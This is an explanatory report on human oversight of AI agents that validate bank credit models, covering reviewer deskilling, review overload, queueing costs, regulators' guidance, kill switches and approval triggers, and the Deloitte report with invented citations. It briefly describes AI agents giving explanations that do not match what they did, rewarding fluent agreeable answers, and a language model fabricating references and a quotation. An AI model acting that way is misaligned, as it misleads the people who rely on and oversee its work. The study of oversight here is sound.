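| People who learn with AI learn less | Randomised experiments with programmers |
| People with less skill catch fewer errors | Beginners resolved fewer defects than advanced programmers, though they may have differed in other ways |
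| Overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them | Mostly users' own accounts |
| Careless approvals make agents' work harder to judge | A possible mechanism, without a direct test |

The fourth step is the central claim, and it still needs a direct test. Researchers could plant errors in analyses and measure what share reviewers catch, have half the reviewers oversee agents for six months while the others keep doing the analysis themselves, and then measure again. The colonoscopy studies come closest, but they measured how well doctors worked without AI rather than how well doctors caught its mistakes.

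Even a bank that buys its agent and never trains it can create a loop similar to the one in the fifth step if it uses past approvals to estimate which outputs are likely to be wrong. Every error that a reviewer approved would count as a right answer, so the routing rule would send fewer outputs of that kind to reviewers.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adapt. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, and the point about authorising actions applies less to validators, who can take days over a finished draft. But among the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied, experience with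 AI agents made no detectable difference to how many silent defects they resolved, so practice with agents may not be enough for people to adapt.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the second objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that people seldom study every detail and that explanations can mislead. No interface can prevent fatigue in a long session or give reviewers expertise they lack. Their reply to this objection is their most convincing, because in several experiments explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers.

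The third is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI developers get better at making systems do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences rewards fluent, agreeable answers. Validation would still need oversight, because even an agent with no bad intentions could accept the developers' claim about segment B.

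Mitchell and colleagues recommend having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's, and planting known errors in the outputs they review. They also recommend regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work. Reviewers should not benefit from approving an output, and employers should drop targets that reward volume. Software could detect warning signs, such as reviews getting shorter while approval rates stay the same, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

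They propose these measures based on earlier research and did not test them together. One advantage of breaks, rotation and audits is that they don't depend on reviewers noticing that their own judgement has slipped.

### A company that doubled its output

Skilled reviewers can still fail if they have too much to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A merged pull request is a proposed code change that has become part of the product.

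By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. He and colleagues' preferred estimate, which compares developers with coworkers in the same month, is that AI use multiplied submissions by about 1.46. Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

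The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| With an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

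The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may read carefully before approving without comment, but the approval alone doesn't show whether they did.

Something similar may be happening in open-source software. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who used AI and had little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

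### What flat revert rates show

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo merged changes, fell slightly. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. These results do not necessarily mean that the lost human review had been unnecessary.

The merge rate says little about quality, because a more lenient review lets more through. The revert rate is better evidence, but it counts only the defects that somebody notices and chooses to undo. An invented example shows how it can stay flat while quality falls:

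| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged per month | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Defective changes that get past review | 20 (2%) | 124 (4%) |
| Share of these that people notice and revert | 50% | 25% |
| Reverts | 10 (1%) | 31 (1%) |
| Defective changes left in | 10 | 93 |

The revert rate is 1% in both months, but more than nine times as many defective changes remain. People could plausibly notice a smaller share of defects when they have less time to look and know less of the code.

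Flat rates could also mean that the dropped reviews had caught little, or that the AI reviewers caught just as much. He and colleagues looked for other signs of trouble and found that bug fixes, relative to new features, were no more likely to follow AI-written changes than developers' other changes. But bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and the data can't show whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. They conclude only that there is no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. Slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain, would not appear in these figures.

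In a bank, the closest thing to a revert is withdrawing a validation finding or an approval. That may happen years later, when borrowers default, so a flat rate of such withdrawals would be even weaker evidence that reviewers are doing their job.

### Why a small increase in work can cause a long queue

At the same company, pull requests that received a written human comment took longer as volume grew. At first, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours, then fell in early 2026 because a smaller share received a written human comment.

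Queueing theory explains why delays can grow much faster than the workload. Let u be utilisation, the share of a reviewer's time that incoming work takes up:

u = outputs arriving per hour × hours per review

In the simplest model, one reviewer takes outputs in order, they arrive at random and review times vary randomly around an average. The average wait before a review starts is then:

Average wait = u / (1 − u) × average review time

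| Utilisation | Average wait, in review times | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 9 | 8.1 |
| 95% | 19 | 18 |

If a review takes an hour, raising a reviewer's utilisation from 80% to 95% adds only 19% more work but increases the average wait from 4 working hours to 19, which is more than two days. It also cuts the reviewer's spare time in a 40-hour week from eight hours to two, leaving less time to catch up after several outputs arrive at once.

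When reviews take up 100% or more of a reviewer's time, the queue keeps growing. If the output doubles for a reviewer who was 80% busy, 64 hours of work arrive in every 40-hour week and 24 hours are left over. The reviewer can get back to 80% by spending half an hour on each review instead of an hour. This can happen without anyone deciding to lower the standard, and a manager who tracks only the queue will see an improvement.

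Real queues differ from the model, but waits still rise steeply near full capacity. If every review took exactly the same time, the waits would halve. If two reviewers shared one queue and were each 95% busy, the average wait would be about 9 review times instead of 19. Waits get longer when work arrives in a rush at the end of a quarter. Reviewing the most valuable outputs first shortens their wait but makes the others wait longer.

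### What the remedies cost

We can estimate what it would cost the invented bank to keep its reviewers skilled and give them enough time. The bank has 1,000 outputs a quarter and 300 hours for reviews, at $150 an hour. Suppose it has five analysts.

Each analyst does ten outputs a quarter by hand before seeing the agent's version. If the agent saves four hours per output after checking, as in the earlier example, doing the 50 outputs by hand takes 200 extra hours, which cost $30,000. The bank recovers some of this because comparing the two versions exposes errors. About 2.5 of the agent's 50 versions would be wrong. Analysts who got every answer right would catch, on average, one more of these than an ordinary review would, saving $20,000 if an uncaught error costs that much.

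The evidence that regular work without AI keeps experts sharp is mixed. The Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI, but their detection rate fell. Alternating between working with and without AI may therefore not be enough if the problem is attention rather than skill. The case for manual work is stronger for juniors, who should do a larger share of it.

**Rotation.** Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, but it is not known how this affects people who review agents' work. If an analyst needs ten hours to get to know a new model and all five move once a quarter, rotation costs $7,500. It also takes analysts away from models they know, and someone new to the scorecard won't remember how segment B behaved last year. Analysts who rotate between doing and reviewing analysis of the same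 models keep that knowledge.

**Training on past errors.** Training sessions should use real drafts with errors that reviewers missed, including omissions, and let analysts look for the errors before anyone reveals them. Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers resolved more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, though practice may have contributed to the improvement. General training about automation bias didn't help people notice omissions in Skitka and colleagues' experiment. A two-hour session each quarter costs $1,500 for five analysts, plus preparation time.

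**A limit on the agent's output** lets it start new work only when the review queue is short enough, for example when each analyst has less than a day's reviewing waiting. The limit should count review hours, because an agent or its users could get round a limit on the number of outputs by making each one bigger. At He and colleagues' company, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

If the bank wants its reviewers to be 80% busy, its 300 hours allow 240 one-hour reviews. With 30% of outputs going to reviewers, the agent can then produce 800 outputs a quarter instead of 1,000. Giving up 200 outputs that each save $600 costs $120,000, less any losses from errors in those outputs. The bank could instead keep all 1,000 by paying $11,250 for 75 more review hours. The extra hours are much cheaper, but only if the bank can find people skilled enough to review well. If nobody is waiting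 for the results, the bank can also let reviewers work closer to full capacity.

The case for a limit rests on queueing theory and one company's experience without one, rather than on a trial. He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity alongside output, with targets for how much people review and how thoroughly. They also advise deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer look at.

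**Protected review time.** The bank's 300 hours come to about five hours a week for each analyst. Reserving those hours for review adds no hours on paper, but it delays the analysts' other work. The best evidence for protecting review time is the flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which people monitored the automation well when they had no other task. This is the measure to introduce first, because a team that is behind on its reviews will cancel the manual work and the training sessions first.

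## What regulators ask for and who is accountable

US regulators do not require banks to do a minimum amount of review. Their main guidance covers the models that analysts validate but not the AI agents that increasingly help with validation.

### The US guidance of April 2026

The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

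Under SR 26-2, how rigorously a bank validates a model should depend on the model's materiality. Materiality combines exposure (how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output) and purpose (what the bank uses the model for). If a bank uses the same scorecard formula for $2 billion of personal loans and a $5 million staff loan scheme, a flaw in the formula would do far more damage in the personal loans. If the bank judges the staff scheme's model to be immaterial, it may only need to keep the model on a list and monitor its performance.

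The guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies write that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. For example, if a weak validation let a discriminatory scorecard through, the bank could not defend itself by saying the guidance was voluntary.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies still expect each bank to choose controls for these tools through its own risk management and governance. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece, argues that the agencies left the tools out because the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework. Because the footnote expects banks to control the tools anyway, it supports that reading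 over some commentators' view that regulators were stepping back.

### When an agent validates a model that is in scope

A credit scorecard is a statistical model, so SR 26-2 covers it. The tools that test it are outside the guidance, because a footnote excludes agents and the agencies' definition of a model excludes deterministic, rule-based software. But the expectations for validation still apply to the scorecard, whoever or whatever runs the tests.

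The agencies expect effective challenge to come from people with the standing to get a model changed. An AI agent lacks that standing. They also write that the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. By that measure, signing a draft without reading it adds nothing. The safest interpretation is that a person has to make the challenge, though an agent can supply evidence for it.

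The agencies' guidance on outside help is probably the closest they come to advice on AI agents. It says a bank that uses external resources should oversee the work, define who is responsible for what and fit the results into its own risk management. The agencies also warn about aggregate risk, because models that share assumptions, data or methods can go wrong together. The same can happen to validations that share an agent. If one agent validates 40 scorecards and accepts the developers' claims about calibration every time, all 40 validations may have the same fault.

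### What US regulators have done since April

In April, the agencies announced that they would also issue a request for information on model risk management for AI, including agents, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. Such a request collects comments and creates no rules. It was still only planned in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and there was no sign of it by late November. The FDIC has published a separate request about IT examinations, which mentions agentic AI only as one of several emerging technologies, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

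According to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), all three agencies were already asking banks in October how they limit AI agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether people remain involved in key decisions and how the bank can shut an agent down. State attorneys general wanted Congress to address agents, which regulators had left out of their guidance, as Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

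On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners evaluate generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence". The framework covers banks' use of AI in risk management, so it applies to an agent that validates models. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, but they can use it to see what examiners are likely to ask.

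Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that banks may need tighter controls when a failure would have serious consequences, when an action would be hard to reverse, or when the system has more autonomy. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions might pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

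A bank should classify a validation agent by the decision its draft supports, as well as by what the agent can do itself. The validation agent in that example can't move money, and an analyst can correct its draft findings. But if the draft wrongly clears the scorecard, the bank may misprice loans to thousands of borrowers before anyone notices.

### From "synthetic employees" to approval triggers

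The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, published a draft of 12 practices for AI in June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. The practices are not binding, but Skadden expects them to influence how supervisors work (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), defines meaningful oversight by whether people have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". An analyst who has 18 minutes to review a draft, can't delay the model's approval and must meet a volume target falls short on all three. The FSB goes further than most rules by suggesting that reviewers be rewarded for the quality of their decisions, and that cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes be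 investigated. Such an investigation would need deliberately planted errors or repeat reviews, because the agent may have been right.

The draft lists approval of every decision, exception handling, and high-level control, in which people set the agent's limits and manage its overall effect. It also includes a "kill switch" to stop the system and a way for customers to appeal.

It ends its advice on agents by suggesting that banks adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison is somewhat useful, since an employee also has a job description, limited access and a manager. But a manager can usually infer from an employee's good work on one task that they will do a similar one well, and can ask them to explain their thinking. An agent may handle 30 calibration checks well and then fail on one that looks the same to a person, and its explanation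 may not describe what it did.

In October the FSB dropped the comparison. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB instead warns in the final text that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. It also calls more intensive human oversight critical for higher-risk uses, and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must get a person's approval. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that agents' capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, so a bank may have to revisit its triggers even if the underlying model stays the same.

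The June draft already suggested human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's agreed scope, and the final version gives these triggers more prominence. In its response to the draft, GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial markets, had asked the FSB to keep to broad principles and not let its examples become detailed requirements.

A bank might require a validation agent to get approval before it drops more than 5% of the records, uses data outside the approved plan or contacts the developers. A program can detect all of these actions. But if the agent simply accepted the claim about segment B, it would not trigger a request for approval, because it would be doing an ordinary task within its limits. Triggers therefore catch unusual actions much better than they catch wrong conclusions.

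### The EU, the UK and Singapore

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

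Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. A bank that builds its own AI scoring system has the duties of both provider and user. EU lawmakers have postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is weakest on automation bias, which it addresses through awareness. Skitka and colleagues' training experiment showed that being aware of the bias doesn't reliably prevent it. Incentives and a review procedure are more promising, and the FSB's draft is clearer about incentives than the Act.

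The Act also has a gap, because Article 14 probably applies to a scoring system but not to an agent that validates it, since the agent doesn't itself assess anyone's creditworthiness. Article 14 might not apply to a simple scorecard either, if the scorecard doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out general principles for model risk in its supervisory statement SS1/23. The statement has been in effect since May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The PRA expects these banks to validate models independently and to make a senior manager responsible for the whole model risk framework. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a language-model agent that drafts findings could count, in which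 case the bank would have to validate the agent as well as the scorecard.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. Under these guidelines, financial institutions would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, and match their controls to the rating. Reliance is a useful addition to the US idea of materiality, because an agent's mistakes matter much less if analysts redo every calculation than if the agent's draft is the only analysis.

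Applied to the scorecard and the agent that validates it, the texts differ as follows:

| Text | Binding? | Covers the scorecard? | Covers the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | No | Yes | No, the bank chooses the controls |
| OCC framework | No, it guides examiners | Not its subject | Yes |
| FSB practices | No | If it uses AI | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from December 2027 | If it counts as AI and scores individuals | Probably not |
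| PRA's SS1/23 | Supervisory expectation | Yes, at banks in scope | Possibly, as a model |
| MAS proposal | Supervisory expectation, if adopted | If it uses AI | Yes |

An international bank would find it simpler to require testing, limits and a responsible owner for the agent in every country than to keep separate rules for each one, and none of these texts would prevent the bank from doing this.

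### What should regulators require?

Most of these authorities want human oversight, but they leave open what a bank has to do to achieve it. One approach is to require a person to approve every consequential decision. The OCC's framework includes such approval among the controls banks should consider, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The approver can stop a bad decision before it does harm, and customers and regulators can question the approver about it. Approval also suits decisions like severity ratings, which no program can verify.

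Critics can object that people approve things without reading them. Supporters can reply that this happens mostly when people face a stream of small requests, and that a good rule would cover only a few large decisions. Suppose the invented bank's 1,000 outputs a quarter belong to 25 validations. If a person approves only the finished validations, the bank's 300 review hours come to 12 hours for each. That is enough time to think, but the approver still has to find the wrong outputs, which average two per validation.

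People can't review every case as the number of agents grows, so another approach is to supervise each agent's limits and results. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* supports this by citing the FSB's June draft, in which the board expects AI to take over some of the monitoring while institutions and individuals stay accountable. Unlike people's attention, a technical limit works as well on the ten-thousandth action as on the first. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common as volume grew.

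But an agent can stay within every limit and still be wrong about segment B, and the defaults that would reveal the error may take years to appear. MSP Advisory, a consultancy that responded to the FSB's draft, complains that the FSB relaxes controls where human monitoring breaks down, when it should redesign them. It wants any AI that oversees another to be "decorrelated" from it, so that the two are less likely to fail together. This would help, because machine reviewers often make the same mistakes as the systems they check, but it can't remove mistakes that come from a document both systems read.

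Supporters of this approach can also answer that defaults are not the only results a bank can measure. If analysts carefully review a random sample of outputs, the bank learns about errors within weeks. It can then focus its review hours where the sample shows they are needed, instead of spreading them thinly over everything.

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. He thinks such policies also do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person overseeing it. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the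 justification before the agency went ahead.

Unlike government agencies, banks could hardly publish every validation for public approval, but a supervisor or the bank's board could judge the evidence. Cost is a more serious objection. Estimating a catch rate to within about ten percentage points requires around 100 seeded errors. If these made up a fifth of the outputs in a separate test, and each review took an hour, the test would take 500 hours and cost $75,000. The bank might have to repeat much of it whenever the supplier changed the model. Small banks would struggle to pay for this, and some would keep worse manual methods because nobody asks for evidence that those work.

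Green's supporters have a good answer on cost, because if the bank plants the 100 errors in work analysts would review anyway, the extra reviews cost only $15,000, plus the time to write the errors. The requirement can also be lighter where less is at stake, and the standard can be the bank's existing practice rather than perfection. Testing analysts on manual validations in the same way would remove the old method's unfair advantage.

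Green's position is the most convincing for consequential uses, because the other two depend on it. Approval protects customers only if approvers catch errors, and supervising results works only if the samples and alarms detect them. A regulator could require evidence that errors are caught without choosing one form of oversight for every bank. In its June draft, the FSB takes a milder version of this position. It expects institutions to assess whether their overseers are effective, but doesn't make permission to use an agent depend on the result.

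### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the person protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

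One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of an aircraft that could still fly. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions and then returned control to them without warning. Bainbridge had described the same problem in process plants a generation earlier.

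Supervising analysis can put people in a similar position. Suppose the bank's managers require analysts to sign all 1,000 outputs in 300 hours. At the hurried catch rate used earlier, the analysts would approve 35 of the 50 errors. If one of those errors causes a large loss, the file will show who approved it, but it may not show who chose the 18-minute average, bought the agent or decided against an extra reviewer.

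The idea doesn't excuse every reviewer. An analyst who had a full day, access to the outcome records and the power to reject the draft, but never opened the records, had enough control to deserve some of the blame. The FSB's three conditions of ability, authority and incentive are a reasonable way to distinguish these cases. Where the bank failed to provide them, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the job.

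Banks can make the conditions of a review visible in advance by recording in each validation file how long the reviewer had, which outputs nobody reviewed and which manager approved the routing rule. The PRA's approach helps because it assigns responsibility for model risk to a senior manager who can change those conditions. An analyst should also be able to refuse to sign, or sign for only the parts they checked, without a penalty for missing the deadline.

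### Deloitte's refund in Australia

A case from consulting shows how accountability can work when an organisation delivers faulty analysis. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the rules and IT system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. After the department published the report in July 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist, including a book attributed to a law professor. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

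The department published a corrected version in October 2025, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model, GPT-4o, for part of the work. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The firm maintained that the corrections didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations. It didn't publicly confirm that AI had caused the errors, although invented references are a typical mistake of language models.

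The department held Deloitte responsible for what it delivered, whichever tool had produced the errors. The same principle should apply to a bank. If an agent fails, the bank may recover some money under its contract with the supplier, but it still answers to customers and regulators for the validation.

The refund did little to restore confidence in the report. Readers can't check a finding if its supporting references don't exist, even if the finding is correct. A program could have looked up every reference before delivery, and a reviewer could have compared the quotation with the judgment in minutes. A reader who knew the field found the errors because the report was public. Validation files are confidential, so a bank can't rely on outsiders to find mistakes its own reviewers miss.
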